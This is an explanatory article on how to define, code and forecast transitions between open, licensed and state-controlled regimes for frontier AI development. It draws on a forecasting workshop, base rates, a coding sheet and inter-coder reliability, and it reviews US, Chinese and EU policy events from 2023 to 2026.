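# Forecasting changes between open, licensed and state-controlled AI development

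## What open, licensed and state-controlled AI development mean

A government can leave advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to whoever can build it (open development), require permission to build or release it (licensed development), or make the main decisions itself (state-controlled development). Forecasting changes between these arrangements means estimating how likely a country is to move from one to another, and by when. Each arrangement is a regime, meaning the rules and practices that determine who may develop, release and use advanced AI in a given jurisdiction at a given time. Most proposals for a tighter regime cover frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at the time, and exclude ordinary software.

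Ordinary software is also the nearest everyday example of an open regime. A programmer can publish a photo editor without official approval, though copyright and fraud law still apply. In an open AI regime, developers need no state permission to train or release a model. In the 1990s, however, US export law required a licence for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, challenged the requirement in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal limits on American AI regulation, recounts that a district court sided with him, that the appeals court took a narrower view of which code counts as speech, and that the case ended without a binding precedent. How far the US constitution protects the publication of software is still unsettled.

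In a licensed AI regime, private developers need the state's approval to train, release, export or give access to some models. The United States regulates new medicines in a similar way. A company picks the compound, pays for the research and owns the result, but it cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence from laboratory and clinical trials. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described "an FDA for AI" as an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks before President Trump signed an order on frontier models in June 2026.

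The usual example of state control is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. The government decided to build the bomb, supplied the infrastructure, imposed secrecy on the scientists and kept the weapons. Private firms did much of the work, so ownership is a poor test of state control. In a state-controlled AI regime, the state decides whether the most advanced models are trained and how they are used, regardless of who owns the company that develops them.

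### Control without ownership, and ownership without control

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), a report on a forecasting workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the finished model, so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit. A project can meet this definition even if a private contractor does all the engineering.

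Two of their near misses help clarify the definition. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and could halt it but never does, and the company releases the model as planned. This doesn't meet the definition because the government never acquires the model. In the second, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model once they have finished it. This doesn't meet the definition either, because the company alone decided to build the model. Both cases would need a closer look under the broader definition of a regime, since a standing power to halt training gives a government far more control than it has over ordinary software publishing. Conversely, a government could run one large project of its own while every private company stayed free to train what it liked, and the regime for those companies would still be open.

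Some writers use "nationalisation" much more loosely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that it starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and so has already begun. But a small non-voting stake of the kind Kalash recommends should not count as a change of regime because, unlike a veto over releases, it takes no decision away from the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* classifies regimes better, according to who has custody of a model, who may authorise its release and who controls access to it. On that reading, China has less need to seize companies than outsiders tend to assume, because registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power already let Beijing steer them.

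### Permission to build and permission to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a licence to develop an AI model from a licence to deploy it widely. Drug approval mostly resembles the licence to deploy. Nuclear power in the US involves both kinds, since an operator needs a permit to construct a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

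Anderljung and colleagues also argued for licensing development, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Thieves can steal it. Developers use models internally and try them on small groups of testers long before launch, so development and deployment overlap. A company may also never intend to release a model, for instance if it only wants to use the model to invent things it can sell. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found fewer precedents for this kind of rule, but US law requires special certification for experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections. They also thought, in 2023, that licensing the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

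Mark and Scher also distinguish two ways to release a model. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). A state could license training, publication of weights and API access separately.

Someone who forecasts that the United States will "license AI" by some date needs to say which activity they mean. For example, the American AI Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before first release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, and deployment would generally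 depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. On this account, the bill would require a licence to release a model but leave the decision to train one with the company. The chance that at least one activity will require a licence is at least as high as the chance for any particular activity, and it could be much higher.

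### Secrecy and open weights

Open weights are trained model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* explains that the developer usually keeps the training data, training code and method private, so outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot reproduce it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, therefore treats open weights as falling short of open-source AI, as IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026) reports.

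An open regime permits open weights without requiring them. OpenAI keeps GPT-5 on its own servers and has published the weights of another model family, gpt-oss. The same company made both choices in the same country, and no official had to approve either release. Counting open-weight models thus measures what companies choose to do, and a fall in the count could come from commercial caution alone. Nor would a licensed regime have to eliminate them, since the state could approve publication for some models or exempt the weaker ones. (The word "licence" is a trap here. An open-weight model usually comes with a copyright licence such as Apache 2.0, by which the developer grants rights to users. It has nothing to do with permission from the state.)

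The same reasoning applies to a company that withholds a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software. This restricted access but was not licensing, because a licence requires a second party who can refuse. A fair test is whether the company could lawfully have changed its mind and released the model the next day. Around 1940, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard similarly agreed among themselves to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb, and Mark and Scher note that official secrecy came later. Voluntary restraint may well make state control more likely. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic had in effect conceded the main premise for state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That justifies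 raising the forecast probability of state control somewhat, but not recording a change as having already happened.

De facto licensing falls between a company's own caution and a formal licence. No law requires developers to get approval, but in practice they cannot do without it. Such an arrangement is difficult to tell apart from friendly consultation, because the evidence is what happens to a company that declines.

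Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or add safeguards to the copies, as the Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out. A regulator can withdraw a drug or order a company to shut down an API, but requiring permission for open weights does little good unless it comes before publication. A government that worries about open weights therefore has a reason to act early. It also faces organised opposition, with nearly 150 companies signing a letter in 2026 against new restrictions on open-weight models.

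### Who uses these forecasts

Developers have the most immediate use for these forecasts. In June 2026 OpenAI planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone at launch, but the US government asked for a limited preview instead, and the company complied. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cites an Axios report that the administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began. A delay that short does little harm. A longer one would do more, and a developer that expects it can write its contracts and schedule its launches accordingly.

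Governments need to know what other governments are likely to do. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works on European policy, built its scenarios for advanced AI around the speed of progress and the concentration of development. It was particularly worried about how concentration elsewhere would affect the EU's economic security. However, Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that overconfident claims about an imminent American project could lead other countries to start their own, and so help bring about the race those claims describe. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* has already drawn on their workshop to argue about how involved the US government should be.

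The forecast helps researchers decide which policies to prepare. In making that choice they assume some probability for each outcome, even if they never state it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, sets out priorities and safeguards in case the US government brings the development of human-level AI under its direct control. If such advice is useful only in that case, raising the probability of the case from 10% to 30% (illustrative figures) triples the expected value of the work.

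### What a forecast has to state

"A 30% chance of nationalisation" means very little without a definition of nationalisation, a country and a date. The workshop's main question was much more exact. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy assumed that AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up leading AI research teams tenfold, would first be developed in the US by 31 December 2035. They then estimated how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire it, and their average answer was 34%.

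The 34% forecast applies only if somebody in the US builds AIR-10 by 2035, so it is not the overall chance that Washington takes over AI by then. If the chance of that condition being met were 50% (an assumption for illustration), the chance that AIR-10 arrives by 2035 *and* comes from a government-led project would be 0.5 × 0.34, or 17%. This figure excludes any takeover that happens without AIR-10.

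Resolution criteria are the written rule that settles whether a forecast event happened. They are most useful when people disagree about the facts. For AIR-10, Anderson-Samways and Delaney proposed randomly assigning research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the candidate system, and having judges compare the results without knowing which was which. They accepted that nobody may ever run such a test, in which case a panel of experts would decide.

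A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a chosen set of comparable cases, and that set is the reference class. The workshop's organisers collected 35 past American innovations, sorted them into five classes and worked out what share of each came from government-led projects:

| Reference class | Share that was government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects (over 0.1% of US GDP) | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
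| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

AIR-10 could plausibly belong in every row, so past cases alone support any estimate from 23% to 78%, depending on which similarities seem to matter. The base rate is a starting point for judgement. The organisers' statistical tool gave 59% when they weighted all five classes equally. The participants had seen the tool, but their final estimates were still far lower.

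Those shares are also counts per technology, with no clock attached. Forecasts of regime change usually need a transition rate, the expected number of transitions per year among cases still in the starting regime, where a transition is a move between regimes that meets a rule fixed in advance. If the rate $\lambda$ stays constant, the probability of at least one transition within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

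At an assumed rate of 0.10 per year, the probability of a change is 9.5% over one year, 39% over five and 63% over ten. It does not reach 100% after ten years because each year's risk applies only to the cases that have not yet changed. The average spell, an unbroken period in one regime, would last $1/\lambda$, or ten years. Confusing the annual rate with the ten-year probability leads to large errors. A forecast of "10% within ten years" implies a rate of about 0.0105 per year, roughly a tenth of the rate in the example. The rate is unlikely to stay constant through a crisis or a change of president, and when it varies, the rate added up over the whole period replaces $\lambda t$.

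Even with clear definitions, forecasters have little historical evidence to use. None of the 35 innovations in the workshop's data passed from a private laboratory to a government one partway through, so the historical frequency of what most people picture as nationalisation is zero, though zero out of 35 does not show that it cannot happen. Observers also disagree about whether licensing has already begun. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Yet the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both call the resulting system de facto licensing.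 Four of the workshop's eleven participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, probably too soon for a slow-moving government to have its own project in place.

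## How to define a regime so that a change can be recognised

Two analysts can agree on every fact about American AI policy since June 2026 and still disagree about whether the United States licenses frontier models, because one goes by the text of the June order and the other by what companies do before a launch. Nobody can score a forecast that leaves this choice open. Forecasters can settle it by coding, which means sorting facts into categories by written rules. They have to write the rules before they look at the cases, because it is easy to stretch a definition to fit the event they expected.

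### Countries, developers and classes of model

A country is too coarse a unit on its own. Most American developers train small models that interest no official, while a handful train frontier models. If one ministry's approval rule for one medical system made a whole country "licensed", almost every country would be licensed already. But a country classified by its typical developer would still count as open even after the state had taken over every frontier project.

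Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The distinction also matters for coding regimes. A duty on a company applies to every model it trains, whereas an order against one product is little evidence of how rival products, or even the same company's next one, will be treated. A coder should therefore record what each rule applies to, then assign the regime code to a class of models within a country (here, frontier models).

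The class of models that a regime covers can change without any change in the law. Suppose a statute requires approval for every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As hardware gets cheaper, the unchanged statute will cover more models each year. This widens coverage within a licensed regime and shouldn't be recorded as a new transition.

Regimes are also harder to define when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a workshop report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts a system as developed in the US if the main decision-makers are US persons or a US entity owns the resulting intellectual property, even if the data centres are abroad. This definition identifies who built the system, but not whose permission the developer needs. A company may be free to launch a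 model in one country and need approval for the same model in another, so the regime should be recorded separately for each jurisdiction.

### Three definitions of government control

Five things are worth recording about any arrangement: who can start or stop training, who can release the model, who holds a copy of the weights, who can export the model or offer access to it abroad, and who owns the developer. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) make finer distinctions, breaking AI openness down into compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives to a model in use). A state could require a permit for any of these. A permit to buy advanced chips, for instance, works as a permit to train a frontier model if nobody can train one without the chips.

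The IAPS test of a government-led project requires two of the five, control over starting and stopping development and custody of the finished model. Official authority is enough for the first, and officials need not choose datasets or settings. For the second, the government must hold a copy of the model, but a contractor may keep one too. A power to halt training narrowly fails the test on its own, as does a law that makes companies hand over finished models, but *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* accepts that the two together could pass.

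Under a looser test, a project counts as government-controlled if the government can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Joint projects with companies or other countries can qualify. In an exploratory count of past inventions that used this test but also allowed fractions, the digital electronic computer of 1943 counted as one-third US-controlled because several actors had developed it under different arrangements. The result depends on how the coder divides up the decisions. If the coder lists ten important decisions and the government makes three, the project fails. If the coder merges the other seven into "commercial matters", the government makes three out of four and the project passes. Anyone using this test should publish the list of decisions first.

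Neither test captures gradual change well. Cheng and Katzke, whose scenarios Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe as deliberately non-probabilistic, call this gradual growth of government control "soft nationalisation". A government adds one policy lever after another, without needing to take ownership, and can apply each lever lightly or heavily. Oversight can range from reporting requirements to officials stationed permanently inside the company. Limits on development can range from disclosure of large training runs, to approval before each run, to a ban. A government can also combine levers, so a company with no state shareholder might face security clearances for its staff, limits on its customers and an official on its board.

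Soft nationalisation describes governments' usual behaviour more accurately than sudden seizure does, but it has a serious weakness as a definition because it has no obvious lower limit. Banks and nuclear plants have inspectors and reporting duties, and nobody calls them softly nationalised. A government contract or a duty to report incidents shouldn't qualify on its own either. The concept is most useful for recording how far a government has gone, and a forecaster still has to specify how far counts as a change of regime.

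### Ownership and control

IAPS also divides state-led projects into five forms. Its tie-break rules depend heavily on when something happened and whether the company agreed to it.

| Form | What happens | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | Any mix of public and private laboratories counts |
| Government lab | One government laboratory does the whole project | The state owns most of it, or officials are a majority of its management or board |
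| Nationalisation | A private laboratory starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | Moving only the half-trained weights is enough |
| Private contractor | One company does the project under a voluntary contract | Still a contract if officials pressed the company to sign |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to do the project | Officials must use a legal instrument to impose the initial contract |

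Ownership is enough to identify only one of these forms, the government lab, and even then it reveals little about who runs the lab. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory but a private partner operates it, while the Navy both owns and operates the Naval Research Laboratory. IAPS counts both as government labs. In a private contractor's project, the state may own only its copy of the model and still decide when training starts and stops.

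A project counts as a government lab if the government takes over the company a month before the decisive training run begins, but as nationalisation if it does so a month after. Most people would call both nationalisation, so a low forecast for that category would be a poor guide to the chance of a takeover. Still, the categories seem to have been clear to the people who used them. The organisers added up each participant's forecasts for the five forms and compared the sum with that person's overall forecast. Seven of the eleven sums matched exactly, three were one percentage point out, and one was eight points out.

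The size of a state's shareholding doesn't show how much control it has, because a share gives it a claim on profits and a vote among other votes, whereas a licensing power lets it refuse permission. A state with 15% of the votes can be outvoted on every decision, but with a single "golden share", which carries a veto over named decisions, it can block a release while owning almost nothing. Current American proposals differ in how much control would come with the shares. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) contrasts the company's idea with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% share and board positions. Government directors might well influence which models the company trains, but a 5% holding like the one the company discussed, paid into a fund that gives citizens dividends, probably wouldn't. Washington already holds roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel,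 according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*, but someone coding regimes can't tell from the size of that holding who approves Intel's products.

### Law, practice and missing documents

A coder should record law and practice in separate columns, because either can exist without the other. A legislature may pass a licensing law that no agency enforces. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the opposite case, in which the White House refused to let Anthropic widen access to a model and Anthropic complied, although the legal basis for the refusal was unclear.

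It is harder to decide when pressure amounts to a requirement. A legal briefing on Mondaq suggests that the voluntary American testing scheme may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. The regime is still open if the pressure comes from customers who avoid untested models rather than from officials who punish the company. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the same scheme as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, which is much stronger evidence of de facto licensing because only a government can carry out that threat.

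A binding promise differs from a licence because developers don't need the state's permission to release a model. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses public commitments that leading AI companies make voluntarily, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might punish them for breaking. The companies also choose their own auditors, who need no government licence.

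Sometimes the coder cannot read a rule because it has not been published. The Center for American Progress reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in early August 2026 without making it public. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. The correct entry in the law column is "unknown", with the date of the last check, because "no" would treat the lack of a published document as evidence that no requirement exists.

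Existing archives help with the law column but not much with practice. AGORA, an online archive, catalogues AI laws and policies one document at a time. Its entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* has a machine-generated summary of the June order, with a warning that an editor has yet to review it. A regime usually rests on several documents plus the behaviour of officials, so a coder has to combine many such entries and check the summaries against the originals.

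The choice of column can change a forecast more than any new evidence would. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a licensing statute by some date is 20%, the chance of an informal arrangement without a statute is 50%, and the chance of neither is 30%. If the question counts only statutes, the forecast is 20%. If it counts "licensing in practice" and the judge has a 40% chance of deciding that the informal arrangement qualifies, the forecast is

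$$0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.40$$

Half of that 40% comes from uncertainty about how a judge will read the question.

### How long a regime must last

The coding sheet below requires a new arrangement to last 90 consecutive days before it counts as a change of regime. Without a minimum duration, every emergency order would count as two transitions, one into the new regime and one back. Four two-week bans in a year would then produce eight transitions in a country whose ordinary rules had never changed.

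The 90-day minimum is a convention, and other minimums can give different counts. For example, if four hypothetical restrictions lasted 14, 40, 120 and 400 days, a 30-day minimum would include three of them, a 90-day minimum two and a 180-day minimum one. Dataset builders should run the count at all three lengths and report whether the results differ.

The 90-day count starts when the requirement begins to bind developers, not when it is announced or when a president signs a law that takes effect a year later. Once the arrangement has lasted 90 days, the coder dates the transition back to the first day. A licence requirement that starts on 1 November completes its 90th day on 29 January, so a question with a deadline of 31 December has to specify whether that counts. The sheet counts it, which means that nobody can give a final "no" until the end of March. A short interruption doesn't end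 the spell, for example if a court suspends a licensing rule for three weeks and then restores it.

This rule leaves out short bans that can have serious effects. A two-week ban can ruin the company concerned, and a series of bans may lead every developer to ask permission before launching. Short bans should go into a separate log of events. If developers do start asking, and officials sometimes refuse, the practice column changes even though no single ban lasted long enough to count.

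### A coding sheet

The sheet covers one class of models in one jurisdiction. The coder fills it in twice, once for law and once for practice.

| Item | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Training | 0 to 4 |
| Release, with API access and open weights separate | 0 to 4 |
| Export and foreign access | 0 to 4 |
| Custody of weights | No state copy; copy for testing only; copy the state may use as it sees fit |
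| Ownership | State share of votes, board seats, special vetoes |
| Dates | First day, last day, any interruptions |
| Evidence | Documents, known refusals, what happened afterwards |

The numbers have the same meaning in each row:

- 0: the developer decides and owes the state nothing beyond ordinary law.
- 1: the developer must report or submit to a test, but the state has no special power to stop it.
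- 2: the developer needs no permission, but the state can step in and stop it.
- 3: the developer needs approval first.
- 4: the state makes the decision.

If training and release are both at 4, the regime is state-controlled. Otherwise, if any entry is 3 or 4, it is licensed. If no entry reaches 3, it is open. Custody and ownership never determine the regime by themselves, though a change in either is a reason to recheck the numbers. Where law and practice give different results, the coder reports both, and calls the regime de facto licensed if only the practice column reaches 3.

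This sheet and the IAPS test can classify the same regime differently. Suppose the president can halt any training run and companies must hand over finished models for the government to use as it likes. IAPS could count a model built under these powers as the product of a government-led project. On the sheet, training scores 2, release scores 0 and the regime is open, because the company can still train and launch models without needing permission. Both answers are defensible, but a forecaster who applies a probability from the workshop to a question written from this sheet will be using an estimate made for a different question.

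### Five invented hard cases

| Case | Highest entry in law | Highest entry in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary test that nobody dares refuse | 0 | 3 | De facto licensed |
| A duty to report, with no veto | 1 | 1 | Open |
| A 5% state shareholding | 0 | 0 | Open |
| A two-week ban on one model | 2 | 2 | Open, with the ban in the event log |
| An export licence that leaves domestic use free | 3 | 3 | Licensed for export, open at home |

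The voluntary test gets a 3 only if we also assume that a company with bad results cannot launch. Companies may be afraid to skip the test without needing to pass it. If every company submits its model and then releases it whatever the testers find, the practice entry is 1. The best evidence is a company that refused the test, or failed it and launched anyway. Where no company has tried either, the coder has to rely on threats, private accounts and unexplained delays, and should mark the entry as uncertain.

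Under a reporting duty, a company informs the state and carries on, but the details can turn the duty into a licence. If the company must file its report 30 days before launch and officials may restart the 30 days whenever they want more information, they can delay the launch indefinitely without formally refusing it. The entry should then be 3.

For the shareholding, the coder needs to read the shareholders' agreement. If the 5% comes with ordinary votes or none, the case is simple. If the agreement lets the state's director block the release of a model, the company needs approval, and the release entry rises to 3 even though the stake is still 5%.

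The two-week ban falls short of the 90-day minimum, but two coders may disagree about whether the government's control ended with it. One may see a brief restriction that the government lifted, while the other sees a government that has shown it can remove a model from the market and could do so again. This power scores a 2 on the sheet, and rises to a 3 only if developers afterwards have to get clearance for their next models.

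An export licence counts as licensing here because the definition of a licensed regime includes approval to export. But a headline that said only "licensed" would mislead, and a question about whether domestic release needs a licence should resolve as "no". Restrictions on foreign access can also affect domestic users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes an American directive against access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, which led the developer to disable its models for all customers. If an export rule makes domestic service impossible, the practice entry for domestic release must change too.

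### When two coders disagree

Two coders should work separately from the same file of evidence and compare answers only at the end. When changes are rare, the share of cases on which they agree overstates how reliably they recognise a change. Suppose they code 100 country-years as open or licensed. Both code 94 as open and 2 as licensed, while coder A alone codes 3 others as licensed and coder B alone codes 1. They agree on 96%, but nearly all of that agreement comes from years that were clearly open.

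Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Coder A chose "open" 95 times and coder B 97 times. If they had assigned these codes at random, they would have agreed on $0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.923$ of the cases. Their observed agreement was 0.96, so kappa is $(0.96 - 0.923)/(1 - 0.923)$, or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of codes. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one category is very rare, so it helps to report a simpler figure beside it. Here, at least one coder saw licensing in six country-years, and both saw it in only two of those.

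Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two coders and missing entries, which makes it more suitable for a dataset with many "unknowns". The coders should calculate either measure separately for each row of the sheet, because they may agree almost perfectly about law and hardly at all about practice, which a single figure would hide. Where agreement is low, they can rewrite the unclear rule, but they have to test it on new cases because they already know each other's answers to the old ones.

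Some disagreements will remain however often the definitions are rewritten. If coder A thinks the United States already has de facto licensing and coder B thinks it is still open, "will the US move to licensing by 2028?" makes no sense to coder A, who thinks the move has already happened. A better question is whether a named entry on the sheet will reach 3 by that date or, if it is already at 3, still be there.

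### Boxes or an ordered scale

The 0-to-4 entries can also serve as a scale on their own. A government might go from no duties to reporting, and then to a power to halt releases, over three years. It would stay in the open box throughout, but its release entry would rise from 0 to 2. The Cairo Review expects American policy to follow roughly this path, starting with visibility through reporting and testing, then moving to conditional permission, and then to "operational integration" with defence and intelligence agencies. It expects outright seizure only after a crisis or if the earlier stages fail. If this forecast is right, most changes in the next few years will be too small to move a regime into a different box.

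A scale is better for following developments and for research with few full transitions to study. It also shows how far coders disagree, since answers of 2 and 3 are closer than answers of 0 and 4, and a weighted kappa counts close answers as partial agreement. Categories are better for forecasts that someone has to score. The IAPS organisers considered treating government leadership as a matter of degree but decided against it because numerical forecasts would have been hard to collect. A forecast question can usually combine the two approaches. For example, "will domestic release reach 3 or higher by 31 December 2028?" uses the scale but has a yes-or-no answer.

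The numbers only rank the levels. Going from 2 to 3 may take legislation, while going from 0 to 1 may take one letter from a ministry, so an average of 2.5 across training and export has no clear meaning. A single scale also can't capture every kind of control. For example, a Chinese laboratory that Beijing steers without owning would stay at zero throughout on a scale of state shareholding.

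## What changed in the United States, China and the European Union from 2023 to 2026

The United States, China and the European Union all tightened their rules on advanced AI at some point between 2023 and 2026, but only China clearly moved from an open regime to a licensed one. The table below applies the coding sheet to the main events. Each event's code is its highest entry in any numbered row. A code of 1 means that developers had to report or undergo tests, 2 means that the state could stop them, and 3 means that they needed approval first.

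| Date | Instrument | Binding force | Duration | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China: rules on generative AI services | Binding | Continuing | 2 in law, 3 in practice |
| 30 October 2023 | US: order with a reporting duty | Binding | About 15 months | 1 |
| January 2025 | US: export rule on model weights | Binding from 15 May 2025 | Withdrawn before it took effect | 3 on paper |
| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties on general-purpose models | Binding | Continuing | 1 |
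| December 2025 | US: order against state AI laws | Federal agencies only | Continuing | 0 |
| 1 January 2026 | California: transparency law | Binding | Continuing | 1 |
| February 2026 | US: Pentagon names Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Military purchasing | End date not established | 0 |
| 2 June 2026 | US: order on voluntary testing | Voluntary for developers | Continuing | 0 in law, practice disputed |
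| 12 June 2026 | US: export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | 18 days | 3 |
| 26 June 2026 | US: limited release of GPT-5.6 | Request | 12 days | 0 in law, 1 or 3 in practice |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: Commission gains enforcement powers | Binding | Continuing | 2 |
| 29 September 2026 | US: accord with six companies, Executive Order 14434 | Voluntary for developers | Continuing | 0 |
| 4 October 2026 | US: Super Intelligence Force | No legal duties on developers | 120 days to report | 0 in law, perhaps 1 in practice |
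| October 2026 | China: draft export controls | None yet | Consultation to 15 November | 3 if adopted |
| 3 December 2026 | US: deadlines under the accord | Voluntary | To 31 January 2027 | 0 |

### A reporting duty and an export rule that never took effect

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to report on them to the government, including the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The Cairo Review traces the duty to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies still didn't need approval to train or release a model, so the regime stayed open. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. That is fair for most of the text, but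 the reporting duty fell on private companies, so a coder who worked only from a catalogue could miss it.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5, which Counsel Stack reprints, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The duty and the measures built on it can therefore end on different dates, and a coder should record both. Although this was a reversal in the everyday sense, the entry on the coding sheet fell from 1 to 0 and the country stayed in the open regime throughout.

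The export rule is harder to classify. The Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule in its last days, in January 2025. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. Days before the 15 May compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

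The export licence lasted about four months if measured from the date the government issued the rule, which is long enough to pass the 90-day minimum. The coding sheet instead counts from the date a rule begins to bind developers, and by that measure the licence lasted zero days. The binding date is the better choice here because no company ever had to apply for the licence. The law column needs a separate check of when the text disappeared, because announcing that an agency will rescind a rule does not rescind it. Even a final rule with a published start date is not near certain to take effect. In February 2025 this one looked settled, although the administration that would have to enforce it had not written it and was already undoing its predecessor's AI policy.

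### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the armed forces could use the company's models. Anthropic had put its model Claude into classified government systems, but refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which counts against it in military purchasing.

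The Cairo Review treats the dispute between Anthropic and the government as one about sovereignty, since each side claimed the right to decide which uses were acceptable. For classification purposes, though, the government was acting as a customer who disliked the seller's terms. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. The coding sheet has no numbered row for the terms on which the state uses a model, so the dispute belongs in the event log. We would have classified it differently if officials had used the designation to force the company to retrain its models or hand over the weights.

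### June 2026

The White House pulled back an executive order on frontier models in late May 2026, then signed a slightly modified version on 2 June. A forecast question asking whether the order would be signed by 31 May would have resolved as "no", two days before the signing.

Under the order, whose text is in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", whom it chooses with officials. The general public gets the model after those partners, so it may wait longer than a month. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as voluntary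 in form but with mandatory implications, and as the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5, which was already publicly available, and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

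The government did not publish the directive. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. The breadth of this use was unprecedented, according to Just Security, because the directive covered every foreign national in the world and models that had previously faced no export controls.

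Officials apparently feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, saying that the technique for doing so found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and outsiders could not check the claim against the government's evidence. The statement is more useful as evidence of procedure. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government before launch, and officials intervened only after the release. Until 12 June, then, government testing did not amount to clearance, and completing it did not protect the developer from later intervention.

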